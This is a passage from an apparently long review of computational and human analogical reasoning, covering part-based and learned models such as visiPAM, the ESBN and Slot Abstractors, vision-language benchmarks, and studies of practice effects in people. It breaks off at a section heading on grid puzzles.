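Ichien and colleagues conclude that people make analogies by learning representations that are useful for many tasks and comparing them efficiently, and that training on one type of analogy problem is unlikely to produce human-like reasoning. The car study gives some support to the first claim, because a fixed comparison matched people's accuracy with no practice on analogies. But several features of the study favoured the part-based model.

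Both approaches had about 30,000 training examples, but the part-based model's examples were more informative. Each labelled picture gives the correct part for every pixel, whereas an analogy problem only shows which of several options is right. The test problems are all about parts and wholes, and the researchers generated them using the same part labels, so the part-based model had already been trained on the perceptual half of the task.

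The formula's results also depend on the vectors used. Somebody chose the 13 categories, and a different choice could change which differences point the same way. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tests whether B − A + C lands near D for a standard set of word analogies, once with vectors from text models and once with vectors averaged from pictures of each concept. The right answer was among the ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model and less than 45% of the time for every vision model. The analogies came from a dataset for words, which puts the vision models at a disadvantage, but the subtraction clearly doesn't work on all image vectors.

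The vector is also a minimal structured representation. It records how much of the picture each part takes up but not where the parts are, so a car with its wheels on the roof could get the same vector as a normal one. The only relation in the model is the difference between a region and a whole. Pixel shares change when the camera moves, which alone would make the model less accurate when the cars face different ways. People are also less accurate in that condition, but may be so for a different reason.

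Ichien and colleagues shrank the pictures to half size because this gave the part-based model its best part recognition and its best score on the four-term analogies. They therefore chose one of its settings partly by its results on the test, which makes its exact match with people's score of 61% less impressive.

The two comparison networks were weak by later standards. The Siamese design dates from 1993 and this version of the Relation Network from 2018, and the researchers in the 2021 study trained both from scratch. They also didn't try to choose wrong options that would penalise the shortcut, as Hill and colleagues did with their contrasting options. The study shows that these two networks failed to learn the analogy from these problems, but not that end-to-end training always fails.

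Finally, Ichien and colleagues chose cars because people see them in only one way. Problems that require re-representation, such as Raven's matrices, would have made the comparison less clear. This is a reasonable design, but it leaves out the ability Chalmers and colleagues considered central. Ichien and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't revise a description. They add that it can't produce an answer without a list of options, while people easily complete ↑ : ↓ :: < : ? with >. They present the model as an example of an approach, not as a full theory of visual analogy.

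### visiPAM on photographs

visiPAM (visual Probabilistic Analogical Mapping), by Webb and colleagues, drops the car-part labels and does keep track of where the parts are. It combines image networks trained for other purposes with the PAM mapping procedure. For two photographs of, say, cats, it works like this:

1. Each photograph comes with marked points, one for each part, such as an ear or a foot. People's annotations supply the points.
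2. An image network called iBOT divides the photograph into small squares and gives each a vector of 1,024 numbers. iBOT learned to do this by filling in hidden squares of unlabelled photographs. The vector at a marked point describes the part found there.
3. For each pair of parts, visiPAM calculates a relation vector from the coordinates. It contains the offset from one part to the other, the offset of each from the centre of the animal, and the angles between these lines.
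4. PAM finds the mapping that best fits the similarities of parts and relations, and visiPAM copies the name of each source part to its counterpart.

The test came from a 2018 study by Choi and colleagues. They trained a network on 37,330 part-matching problems with cows, dogs, people and sheep, then tested it on cats and horses. Webb and colleagues used the same test problems and added two sets of their own. The scores are the percentage of parts matched correctly. In the rows "parts only" and "relations only", the mapping uses only that kind of similarity.

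| | Cat to cat, horse to horse | Car to car, plane to plane | Cat to horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| visiPAM | 63.2 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| visiPAM, parts only | 55.5 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| visiPAM, relations only | 47.8 | 63.7 | 51.5 |
| Choi's trained network | 46.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Guessing | 10 | 26 | 20 |

The three columns have different numbers of parts, so guessing is easier in some. Webb and colleagues correct for this by reporting how far visiPAM gets from chance accuracy to 100%, which is between 59% and 60% of the way in all three. Using both kinds of similarity is always better than using one. People are also sensitive to both, and researchers have often treated their attention to surface resemblance as a weakness. Webb and colleagues suggest that it may instead be useful in complicated scenes.

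Choi's network has explicit structure too, so the gap between 63.2% and 46.6% doesn't show that structure beats training. It also receives the locations of the parts, scores the spatial relations between them and enforces a one-to-one mapping. Both solvers are in the explicit-structure row of the grid in the first section, and they differ in whether they learned the comparison from matching problems.

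The two systems also differ in how they describe the parts. Even when visiPAM ignores relations, it scores 55.5%, nine points above the trained network. Roughly half of its lead therefore comes from iBOT's vectors together with the one-to-one preference, and iBOT is several years newer than Choi's network. iBOT had also seen cats, which were new to the trained network, because it learned from ImageNet, a photograph collection with several breeds of cat. A fairer rival would have been a network that learned to compare iBOT's vectors.

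The given points also remove much of the work. Most solvers have to find the ear before they can match it, but visiPAM is given its location, though not its label. visiPAM also relies on human annotations for the centre of the animal, which it calculates from outlines of the parts.

Its mistakes come from how it represents the input. Many involve swapping left and right, such as matching one horse's left foot to the other's right foot. Its accuracy on planes was only 42.5%, probably because planes appear in many poses and the two-dimensional coordinates of a photograph don't capture how their parts relate in space. The 69.5% for vehicles is the average of cars and planes, so its accuracy on cars must have been about 96%. Adding information about which parts are connected improved its scores.

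### Chairs and horses

To see whether better spatial information would help, Webb and colleagues used 3D models of eight chairs and eight animals. They asked people to do the marker task on pairs of pictures of these objects, showing either two of the same kind or a chair and an animal. The analysis included 41 students. Their markers were on average 8 pixels from the group's mean position when both objects were of the same kind and 32 pixels when they weren't. Sometimes people split into two groups, one matching the back of a chair to a horse's back and the other to its head.

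visiPAM received about 2,000 points from the surface of each object instead of a picture. A network that had learned to label the parts of man-made objects gave each point a vector, and visiPAM grouped the points into eight clusters that served as its entities. The network had never trained on animals. visiPAM's markers were on average 25 pixels from people's mean position, compared with 20 for individual people, and like people it strayed further when matching a chair with an animal.

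Across all the problems, the correlation between people's distances and visiPAM's was 0.70, compared with 0.61 with parts only and 0.60 with relations only. This means that visiPAM tended to land further from the mean on problems where people disagreed more with each other. It doesn't measure how well visiPAM and people agreed about where the markers go.

The correlation also depends on modelling choices. In the 2022 preprint, Webb and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.64 for the full model and 0.15 with relations only. For the published version, they added offsets to the 3D relation vectors, gave parts more weight in the mapping, changed how the model places a marker within a matched part and used slightly fewer objects. Using both kinds of similarity still worked better than using either alone, but relations alone went from almost no correlation to about the same correlation as parts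 alone.

People could also leave a marker where it was if they saw no analogy, whereas visiPAM always gives an answer. In comparisons between chairs and animals, people did this with about 31% of the markers, and the analysis excludes those cases.

Webb and colleagues list several limits of visiPAM. It can't derive an object's 3D shape from a photograph the way people can. It has no information about what an object's parts are for, although this influenced people's answers. It also finishes describing the pictures before it starts the mapping, so the mapping can't change the description. They propose letting the mapping adjust how much attention the image network pays to different features, which would bring visiPAM closer to the kind of feedback Copycat had.

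### Later tests with vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, have had far broader training than either network in the car study and could in principle solve such problems without practice. Two benchmarks from May 2026 closely resemble the two car tasks. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models at the end of 2026.

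*VisAnalog* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, 2026) tests models on four-term analogies between photographs. A program edits photograph A to make B, for example by rotating it, flipping it, shifting its colours or swapping two quarters. It edits a different photograph, C, in the same way to make D. The model receives A, B and C and answers a multiple-choice question about D, such as where the text on an aircraft would be and whether it would be upside down. OpenAI's o3 answered 77.4% correctly when there was one edit, 49.0% with three and 30.7% with four, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The human scores of 90% to 100% come from two annotators who agreed on answers to only 40 questions and knew the list of possible edits.

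As in the car study, Li and colleagues checked for shortcuts by changing the pictures. Models given C in place of D did worse than chance, so the questions can't be answered from the unedited picture. Models given D itself were often more than 80% accurate. Li and colleagues also told two models exactly which edits to apply. On questions with three edits, this raised the accuracy of one of them, InternVL3.5-38B, from 21.7% to 62.4%, compared with 77.7% when it could look at D. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from working out the relation between A and B, the step that the Relation Network had skipped.

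Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *SOCO*, tested part matching on 4,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal and object. One photograph has a marked point, such as the centre of the front left wheel of a bus, and the solver chooses the matching point among four in another photograph. An answer counts only if the model gives it for all four orderings of the options, so a solver that guesses once and keeps the same point for every ordering would get 25%.

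The best of seven vision-language models scored 34.2%. When the researchers replaced the first photograph with a verbal description, models did better, and the best score rose to 54.0%. DINOv2, an image network that learned without labels, scored 81.0% without using language or being trained on matching. The program picked the point whose DINOv2 vector had the highest cosine similarity to the marked point's vector. The car study did not include a fixed comparison like this one, which uses general-purpose vectors and no part labels. The method works well when parts look different from each other.

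Matching parts by appearance works much less well when the parts look alike. In a harder version without answer options, DINOv2 found the right kind of part 78.9% of the time but the right instance of it only 60.4% of the time. For furniture, where a chair has four similar legs, the figures were 77.5% and 45.5%. Between different categories, such as a car and a bus, it found the right instance 54.9% of the time. These are the same left-and-right errors that visiPAM made, and comparing appearances can't fix them, because the solver has to use the position of a part within the whole object. iBOT, the image network visiPAM uses, found the right instance 39.6% of the time, so visiPAM might improve by switching to a newer network.

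Dünkel and colleagues also tested how much training on the task helps. Adding a single layer of weights on top of DINOv2, trained on 100 pairs of photographs, raised its score from 60.4% to 69.8%. They then took a matcher that others had designed for the SPair-71k dataset and trained it on that dataset. It scored well above 80% on new photographs from SPair-71k but clearly lower on SOCO. Compared with using the same kind of image vectors without this training, it did better on animals, vehicles and furniture, but 8.6 points worse on hand-held objects.

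## How much experience people bring to an analogy problem

The case for computing analogies relies on the claim that people can solve a new type of analogy problem with little more than instructions. That claim is about practice on the type of problem, such as having solved matrix problems before, not general experience with relations, such as knowing that a door is part of a car or that heads are above shoulders. Someone who has never practiced a type of problem can still have a lifetime of general experience, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

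### Preschoolers and mountains with knees

The best evidence that practice is unnecessary comes from young children. In a 1977 experiment, Gentner asked ten preschoolers aged four or five, ten first graders and ten college students where a mountain's knee would be. They also placed six body parts on trees that were upright, lying on their side or upside down. A good answer had to follow the tree's orientation, so the head belonged near the bottom of the picture when the tree was upside down.

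The preschoolers averaged 0.87 reversals per tree, the first graders 0.60 and the adults 0.88. Six body parts form 15 pairs, so placing them at random would produce 7.5 reversals on average. Gentner left out two of the 14 preschoolers she first tested and two of the 16 adults because they misunderstood the task. Instructions alone were therefore enough for most preschoolers and adults to understand it. With ten people in a group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between ages.

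In a second task, people placed eyes and a mouth on mountains with misleading crags, some of which looked like eyes below a mouth. The adults did worse than the children, putting features on the drawn details in 59 of 60 mappings, compared with 17 for the first graders and 7 for the preschoolers. Gentner suggests the adults may have been trying to be more artistic or more precise.

Gentner chose bodies, trees and mountains because four-year-olds already know them. Earlier experiments had asked children about metaphors such as a "bitter" person, which a child can fail to understand just from not knowing how adults talk about personality. Gentner's four-year-olds had no practice on the task, but they had plenty of experience with the relations in it.

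### What repeated testing adds

Practice on a type of problem helps adults. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies with 134,436 people and found that scores on cognitive tests rose by 0.26 standard deviations on a retest, or about 4 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. The gain depends on how similar the two tests are. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a 2025 review, gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the same test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version.

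Some of the gain from retaking an identical test could come from remembering answers. But the review also notes that people often gain almost as much when the new questions differ from the old ones only on the surface, so they must be learning something about how the problems work.

The gains also stop quickly. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies and found no further improvement after the third test. Their analysis covers many kinds of test, including memory and speed, so it is only a rough guide to matrix problems.

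Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, measured the effect directly on matrix problems. They analysed results from 225 adults who took seven online matrix tests, three or four days apart. Each test had 13 new problems of matched difficulty, with 16 answer options per problem. Before the first test, the researchers explained every rule and gave a training exercise on each. People who couldn't solve an exercise in three attempts had to stop. During the tests, people learned immediately whether each answer was right.

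| Change between tests | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First to second | 0.72 |
| Second to third | 0.16 |
| Third to fourth | 0.22 |
| Fourth to fifth | −0.13 (not significant) |

People solved 59% of the problems on the first test, where guessing would give about 6%, and 76% on the fourth. They reached their best level after 39 problems, whereas the networks trained on PGM saw 1.2 million. Practice on this type of problem improved people's scores, but they could already solve most of them without it.

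The 59% depends on some preparation. These people knew the rules and only had to recognise them, while someone taking a Raven test has to discover the rules. Almost half of them studied psychology, so some had probably seen matrix tests before. The researchers also left out 51 people who repeatedly got perfect scores, which could distort the size of the gains.

People may score higher on a retest because they have become better at reasoning or because they have picked up tricks that work only on that test, such as ruling out wrong options. They may also have scored below their true level at first because they were anxious or unsure what to do. Jendryczko and colleagues measured anxiety before each test and estimated how much it lowered scores. Anxiety had a clear effect only on the first two tests, but scores kept rising until the fourth, so it can't explain all the improvement.

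### From matching objects to matching relations

Children's performance on analogies changes a great deal between the ages of about four and fourteen. Gentner (1988), in *Metaphor as Structure Mapping*, called this the *relational shift*. Gentner (1995) recounts that when asked why a tape recorder is like a camera, six-year-olds said that both are metal and black, while nine-year-olds and adults mostly said that both can record something for later.

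It's not obvious how this fits with the preschoolers who did as well as adults on trees. One explanation is that children fall back on resemblance when they don't know the relation well, and even a four-year-old knows the layout of a body. Usha Goswami and Ann Brown's experiments around 1990 support this explanation. They found that children aged three to six completed four-term analogies when the materials were familiar, although Jean Piaget's earlier studies had found little sign of the ability in children as old as 12.

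Another explanation is control, the ability to ignore a tempting resemblance while comparing relations. In experiments published in 2006, Lindsey Richland, Robert Morrison and Keith Holyoak showed three-year-olds a picture of a dog chasing a cat and another of a mother chasing a boy. The children could tell that the cat and the boy played the same part, but they did badly if the second picture contained a distracting object or if the problem combined two relations. Seven-year-olds could cope with either difficulty alone, and 14-year-olds with both at once. Children of all these ages were familiar with chasing, so knowledge of the relation doesn't easily explain these results.

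### Analogy as a by-product of learning relations

Kollias and McClelland (2013), in *Context, cortex, and associations*, built a working model of the knowledge explanation by training a neural network on facts, without any training on analogy problems. Each fact has two items and the relation between them, such as pig, boar and *domesticated form of*. Given any two of these, the network learned to fill in the third.

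To solve pig : boar :: dog : ?, with wolf and cat as the options, the program uses two copies of the trained network that share one set of relation units:

1. One copy receives pig and boar. The other receives dog and one of the options, say wolf.
2. Both copies activate the shared relation units. The relation from pig to boar has nearly the same pattern as the relation from dog to wolf, so the two copies reinforce each other.
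3. The program stops supplying wolf but keeps the other three words, and measures how active the unit for wolf remains.
4. It repeats the process with cat and picks the option that stays more active.

Dog and cat appear together more often in the training facts than dog and wolf, which favors cat as the answer. Early in training, the network relied on this kind of association, so it did worse than guessing on problems where the wrong option was the more frequent partner. It began to improve on those problems after about 80 passes through the facts and preferred the right answers after about 130. By 350 passes, five such networks averaged 97% on all problem types, where guessing gives 50%. Nothing else about the networks changed, so their relational shift came from learning the facts better.

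Damaging the networks also reproduced some effects of brain disease. Patients with frontal damage tend to choose the strongly associated word, and the networks did the same when Kollias and McClelland weakened the units that hold the first pair of words. Patients with temporal lobe damage do worse on all types of problem, as the networks did after randomly losing 42% of their connections. The match is only qualitative, and the networks relied on associations more heavily than the patients did.

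Kollias and McClelland acknowledge that they don't explain where the relation patterns come from. They wrote the patterns themselves, each with 14 of 128 units active. Two examples of the same relation share 12 active units, while different relations share none. The network learns which pattern belongs to each pair, but it never has to discover that pig and boar are related as dog and wolf are, because the patterns already contain that similarity. It was also trained on every pair in the test questions.

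Within those limits, the model shows that ordinary learning about relations can be enough for four-term analogies if something else supplies the comparison. Here, the modellers supplied it by joining the two copies by hand. BART and PAM similarly combine learned relations with a fixed comparison.

### Six months of geometric analogies

A 1997 longitudinal study by Bettina Hosenfeld and colleagues bears on both explanations because it followed the same children through repeated practice. Doumas, Morrison and Richland (2018) describe the study and fit a model to it in *Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning*. Eighty children aged six and seven took part, and the analysis covers 71 of them. They had eight sessions of 20 problems each over about five months.

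The problems were four-term analogies, not matrices, and used simple shapes. A shape might double, shrink or move inside another shape between A and B, and the child had to change C in the same way and draw the result. Because the children drew their answers, they couldn't use the shortcuts that a list of options allows. Each session began with three practice analogies, and the children got feedback on their errors.

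The children fell into three groups. *Analogical* reasoners solved most problems by analogy from the start. *Transitional* reasoners rarely did so at first but usually did by the end. *Non-analogical* reasoners still answered mostly in other ways, such as copying a shape from the question, even after 160 problems with feedback.

Doumas and colleagues propose that the groups differed in inhibitory control. In their model, a program called DORA, which learns relations by comparing objects, learned the changes that occur in the problems. An older program, LISA, used what DORA had learned to solve them. In both programs, a single number sets how strongly competing ideas suppress one another. If it is low, irrelevant features get into working memory, which makes relations harder to learn and to use.

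They ran DORA 100 times for each group, with inhibition averaging 0.4 for the non-analogical group, 0.6 for the transitional group and 0.8 for the analogical group. DORA made 100 learning comparisons before each simulated session. In another version, it made 300 for the analogical group, as if these children had learned more before the study. The table shows the percentage of answers of each type.

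| Group | Analogical | Incomplete | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-analogical children | 21 | 21 | 58 |
| Model, low inhibition | 25 | 17 | 58 |
| Transitional children | 56 | 28 | 16 |
| Model, medium inhibition | 57 | 26 | 17 |
| Analogical children | 78 | 18 | 3 |
| Model, high inhibition | 77 | 17 | 6 |
| Model, high inhibition and head start | 85 | 13 | 2 |

The model fits closely, but the researchers chose its three levels of inhibition to match three groups they already knew about, and they had no measurements of the children's inhibitory control. The model shows that differences in inhibition could produce the three patterns, but not that they did. Better evidence comes from a separate study by Richland and Margaret Burchinal, in which tests of inhibition and planning at school entry predicted how much children's analogy scores grew by adolescence.

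Doumas and colleagues prefer the version with the head start because it matches the analogical children's progress over the sessions more closely. But the version without the head start better matches the types of answer these children gave, so the study doesn't settle how much prior knowledge they had.

DORA compares randomly chosen objects and never sees an analogy problem while it learns, so all its improvement comes from general experience with relations. The children practised analogy problems while also gaining general experience at school and as they grew older. They all did the same sessions, so the study can't show how much of their improvement came from the practice.

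### An extra year of school

School gives children a great deal of general experience, and researchers can estimate its effect because the amount of schooling sometimes varies for arbitrary reasons. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis of 42 datasets found that an extra year adds between 1 and 5 IQ points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*. Norway provided one of the natural experiments when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 points per extra year among more than 100,000 Norwegian men who took an IQ test on entering military service.

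These figures are for intelligence tests in general, of which matrix problems are at most a part. More relevant evidence comes from *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), a study of 6,567 American children aged nine to eleven. It used the age cut-off for school entry, which puts children of nearly the same age in different grades. A year of school added 0.14 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points, to a fluid intelligence score, which is meant to measure reasoning and not acquired knowledge. But the five tests behind that score measure things like speed, attention and memory, and none is a matrix test. Matrix reasoning was one of nine tests in a broader score, which also rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

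An extra year of school might improve these scores by teaching children relations, improving their concentration or giving them more experience of tests, and the estimates can't separate these effects. They also compare children who already have a lot of general experience with children who have slightly more. Even Gentner's preschoolers had seen bodies and trees for four years. The evidence shows that people who know the relations a type of problem uses can solve it without practice on that type, but none of these studies shows that they could do so without the years in which they learned those relations.

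## Networks that learn analogy from fewer problems

Trained networks need far more practice problems than people do, and SME and PAM need something else to supply the entities and relations. As a compromise, some researchers train networks on problems but build them so that they have to work with relations. They expect these networks to need fewer problems.

### Passing on only the relations

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, call this design the *relational bottleneck*. They define it as any mechanism that lets only relations through from the perceptual part of a system to the part that reasons. If perception produces a vector xᵢ for each item, the reasoning part receives only

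R = { r(xᵢ, xⱼ) }, for all pairs with i ≠ j

The function r takes two items and returns a relation between them. It is usually an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.

Take the sequence dog, cat, dog, which has the pattern ABA. With invented vectors of (1, 0) for the dog and (0, 1) for the cat, the inner products are:

| | dog | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
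| **dog** | – | 0 | 1 |
| **cat** | 0 | – | 0 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | – |

Now replace the animals with plane, car, plane, where the plane is (0.6, 0.8) and the car is (0.8, −0.6). The vectors are different, but the inner products are the same. A network that receives only this table can't tell dogs from planes, so whatever it learns about ABA from animals also applies to vehicles. Dog, cat, cat produces a different table, because the 1s then connect the second and third items. (Real vectors are messier. A dog resembles a cat more than a plane resembles a car, so the 0s would not be exactly equal.)

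An inner product is the same whichever item comes first, so it can't represent "larger than". The usual remedy is to give each item two vectors, one for each side of the comparison. If an item of size s has the vectors (s, 1) and (1, −s), comparing an item of size 5 with one of size 3 gives 5 − 3 = 2, and the reverse gives −2. But using two vectors weakens the bottleneck, because training could make the second vector identical for every item. Each entry in the table would then describe one item alone, and information about that item's identity would pass through the bottleneck.

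The Wild Relation Network also compares items in pairs, but it uses a general-purpose network that can pass on anything about the two items. Webb and colleagues argue that such designs are prone to shortcuts, and the Relation Network in the car study learned one. The bottleneck also has a drawback, since some problems need information about the entities. PAM and visiPAM did best when they used both entities and relations, and Webb and colleagues suggest that a future version could let through a controlled amount of other information.

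### A memory that keeps labels apart from images

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) introduced in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, applies the bottleneck to a series of pictures. One part of it turns each picture into a vector. Another part, the controller, processes the problem step by step and never receives those vectors. The two parts interact only through a memory with two columns. For dog, cat, dog, it works like this:

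1. The image part turns the first dog into a vector. The controller, which has received nothing so far, produces a label. The program stores the vector and the label side by side.
2. The program compares the cat's vector with the stored one. They match poorly, so the controller receives the first label with a low confidence value. The cat's vector goes into memory with a label of its own.
3. The program compares the second dog's vector with both stored vectors. If the inner products are 4 and 0, the stored labels get weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The controller therefore receives almost exactly the first label, this time with high confidence.
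4. The controller turns the series of labels and confidence values into an answer.

A plane, a car and a plane would give the controller nearly the same series as other pictures in that pattern. The controller was not told which labels to use, but it learned to produce very similar ones for familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which is why Webb and colleagues call them emergent symbols.

They tested the network on four tasks made from pictures of 100 written characters. In the hardest version of most tasks, training used only five characters and the test used the other 95. The table compares the ESBN with a transformer and with a Neural Turing Machine, which also has a memory but feeds the image vectors directly to its controller. Scores are percentages of test problems answered correctly, averaged over ten trained networks.

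| Task | Training problems | Guessing | ESBN | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different (two characters in training) | 4 | 50 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.3 |
| Same or different | 40 | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| Choose the pair with the same relation as a given pair | 480 | 50 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Complete a row that contains the same three characters as the row above | 360 | 25 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 34.0 |
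| Continue an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern | 8,640 | 25 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 64.9 |

The gap between the two networks with memories suggests that keeping labels apart from images matters more than having a memory. Webb and colleagues note in their review that, with enough training data, a similar separation can develop in networks that don't have it built in.

But the ESBN also depends on rescaling the vectors in a problem relative to one another, which every network in the table does first. Without this step, it performed at chance on the first three rows of the table and scored 62.0% on the fourth. The pictures are also very easy to process, since each contains one character. The network did about as well when its image-processing part was replaced with a random, untrained one. All four tasks can be solved by checking which characters repeat. Webb and colleagues did not test the ESBN on PGM or RAVEN,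 whose panels contain many objects and whose rules include progressions.

### From single characters to crowded panels

Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, extended the idea to panels with many objects. Their network handles a PGM problem as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns each panel into a grid of vectors, one for each location.
2. Sixteen *slots*, which are vectors with random starting values, divide the locations among themselves over three rounds. Each slot ends up summarising roughly one object. This part had learned to do so beforehand by reconstructing panels from their slots, without labels for the objects.
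3. The network separates each slot into a feature vector zᵢ, for what the object looks like, and a position vector mᵢ, for where it is.
4. It compares the features of every pair of objects and uses the results as weights for mixing the position vectors.
5. It repeats this through 24 layers. Between comparisons, an ordinary attention step mixes the results with one another, so later layers can represent relations between relations.
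6. It averages the results into a score for one candidate answer, then repeats the process for the others.

Step 4 contains the bottleneck. With s starting out as the position vectors m, each layer computes

w_ij = softmax_j[ (W_q zᵢ) · (W_k zⱼ) / √D ]

new sᵢ = Σⱼ w_ij W_v sⱼ

Here the W's are learned weights, D is the length of the vectors, and softmax makes the weights for each object add up to 1. The features determine how much each position counts but never become part of s, so the later steps have no direct access to an object's shape or shade.

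Mondal and colleagues first repeated the four character tasks with the same numbers of training problems, but put all the objects in one image and shifted each at random by a few pixels. The Slot Abstractor scored between 91.6% and 96.4%. The ESBN, which received the same kind of slots, was at chance on three of the four tasks. One likely reason is that slots have no fixed order, while the ESBN relies on items arriving in order. When the researchers replaced the Slot Abstractor's bottleneck with ordinary attention, which does pass on features, its scores fell to between 43.9% and 80.0%. This drop is strong evidence that the bottleneck helps when the relations are "same" and "different" and training problems are scarce.

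The PGM results are less impressive. Each network in the next table trained on 1.2 million problems without rule labels, and the researchers trained the Slot Abstractor only once for each test. PredRNet is a 2023 network designed for matrix problems. The last column gives the paper's best score for any network other than the Slot Abstractor.

| Test problems contain | Slot Abstractor (%) | PredRNet (%) | Best other network (%) |
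|---|---|---|---|
| nothing new (neutral) | 91.5 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| sizes or shades between the trained ones | 91.6 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| a new pairing of familiar attributes | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| a new pairing of familiar triples | 78.3 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| a triple absent from training | 20.4 | 23.4 | 32.1 |
| rules about line type, absent from training | 16.7 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| rules about shape colour, absent from training | 14.3 | 13.1 | 16.9 |
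| sizes or shades beyond the trained range | 39.3 | 19.7 | 29.0 |

The Slot Abstractor had a clear lead on new values and new pairings of triples, but it did no better than the others when a rule applied to an attribute that had no rule in training. The bottleneck may help little there because the network still has to learn which features to compare. If the colour of shapes never matters in training, W_q and W_k are not trained to preserve it. By 2025 other networks had overtaken the Slot Abstractor on everything except values beyond the trained range.

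The Slot Abstractor saves some data. With 20% of the training set, or 240,000 problems, it scored 71.3% on the neutral test, compared with 53.4% for the network that did best with the full set. But 240,000 is still hundreds of times more than the few hundred problems that were enough for the simplest tasks.

### Learning the matching procedure

The Analogical Matching Network takes the same kind of structured descriptions as SME, so Crouse and colleagues could use it to test whether a network can learn the mapping rules from examples.

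The network first removes the names, because a mapping should depend on structure. It replaces MASS, for example, with a random label that is the same on both sides of the analogy. It also makes a second copy of each description in which every entity has its own identifier, so that it can tell similar items apart. It then encodes each statement together with everything inside it, lists the pairs of statements with matching structure, adds pairs to the mapping one at a time, and determines when to stop. It scores each new pair against those already chosen. Nothing prevents it from using an entity twice, so it has to learn to avoid this from the training examples.

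A program generated the 100,000 training examples. For each one, it made a random structure, copied it into both the source and the target, and built different random statements on top of each copy. The shared structure gives the correct mapping. The average example had about 41 items on each side and 27 correct pairs.

Crouse and colleagues then tested the network on comparisons from earlier studies that used SME. The names and content in these comparisons were new to the network. They ran each problem 16 times with different random labels and kept the mapping that agreed most with the others.

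| Test problems | Number | Free of errors (%) | Valid, with the same score as SME's mapping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric analogies | 866 | 78.8 | 71.4 |
| Finding the odd figure out | 3,405 | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| Moral dilemmas | 420 | 32.9 | 16.4 |

On average, the valid parts of the network's mappings scored between 95% and 104% of SME's. In 7% to 8% of the problems, the network found a valid mapping that scored higher than SME's, which is possible because SME's greedy merging can miss the best one. But many of the network's mappings broke a rule. In the odd-figure problems, 13% of its pairs violated one-to-one mapping, which SME enforces automatically. Even on new synthetic problems of the kind it had trained on, only 69.5% of its mappings were free of errors. The network learned most of structure mapping from synthetic problems and could apply it to real descriptions, but 100,000 examples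 did not teach it to reliably avoid using an entity twice, which a few lines of code can forbid.

Ling, Chowdhury and colleagues (2022) therefore restored the rules in *DeepGAR*. Their network searches for a whole table of pairings at once, and its training objective penalizes each broken constraint, including pairings that aren't one-to-one. These penalties discourage violations but do not rule them out. They report that the network's mappings agreed with the correct ones about 15% better on average than those of earlier networks, on a score that counts both missing and wrong pairs.

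### Learned perception and calculated rules

Neuro-symbolic systems for matrix problems can use the opposite division of labour, with a network that learns to perceive and a fixed procedure that does the reasoning. The solver in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) is given RAVEN's rules in advance, but not the objects' attributes.

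1. A network examines regions of each panel and estimates how likely each one is to contain an object, and what its shape, size and shade are.
2. The program combines these estimates for the whole panel. Suppose a panel has two regions, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of containing an object. The probability of one object is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the probability of two is 0.18. The program assumes that no panel is empty, so it rescales these to 0.80 and 0.20.
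3. For each attribute, it calculates how well each rule fits the eight panels:

   P(rule) ∝ Σ Π P(panel i has value vᵢ)

The sum covers every set of values v₁, …, v₈ that obeys the rule, and the product covers the eight panels.
4. It applies the most probable rule to the last row. Suppose the rule is addition, the first panel is the one described above, and the second has two objects with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. The missing panel then has three objects with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
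5. It chooses the candidate whose estimated attributes differ least from this prediction.

Every step is a smooth calculation except the choice of a rule, which needs a special training method. Training can therefore use errors in the answer to correct the perception network. The researchers also supplied the correct rules during training, but not the attributes of the objects.

Zhang and colleagues trained the solver on 6,000 problems from a single layout, a two-by-two grid of objects, and then tested it on all seven. It averaged 65.0% on RAVEN and 77.0% on I-RAVEN. CoPINet, trained in the same way, scored 53.0% and 22.8%, and the Wild Relation Network scored 9.9% and 14.9%. (Yuan and Song's comparison gives CoPINet the same two scores, so the fall reported earlier probably comes from networks trained on one layout, not from the corrected answer options alone.)

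The solver's accuracy varied widely between layouts. On I-RAVEN it scored 97.4% when one object was above another and 45.6% on a three-by-three grid. Each object adds some uncertainty to the estimates, and with up to nine objects the solver often picks the wrong rule. It can also find only the rules on its list, a limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) removes part of this hand-coding by learning the rules' formulas from examples.

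### Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

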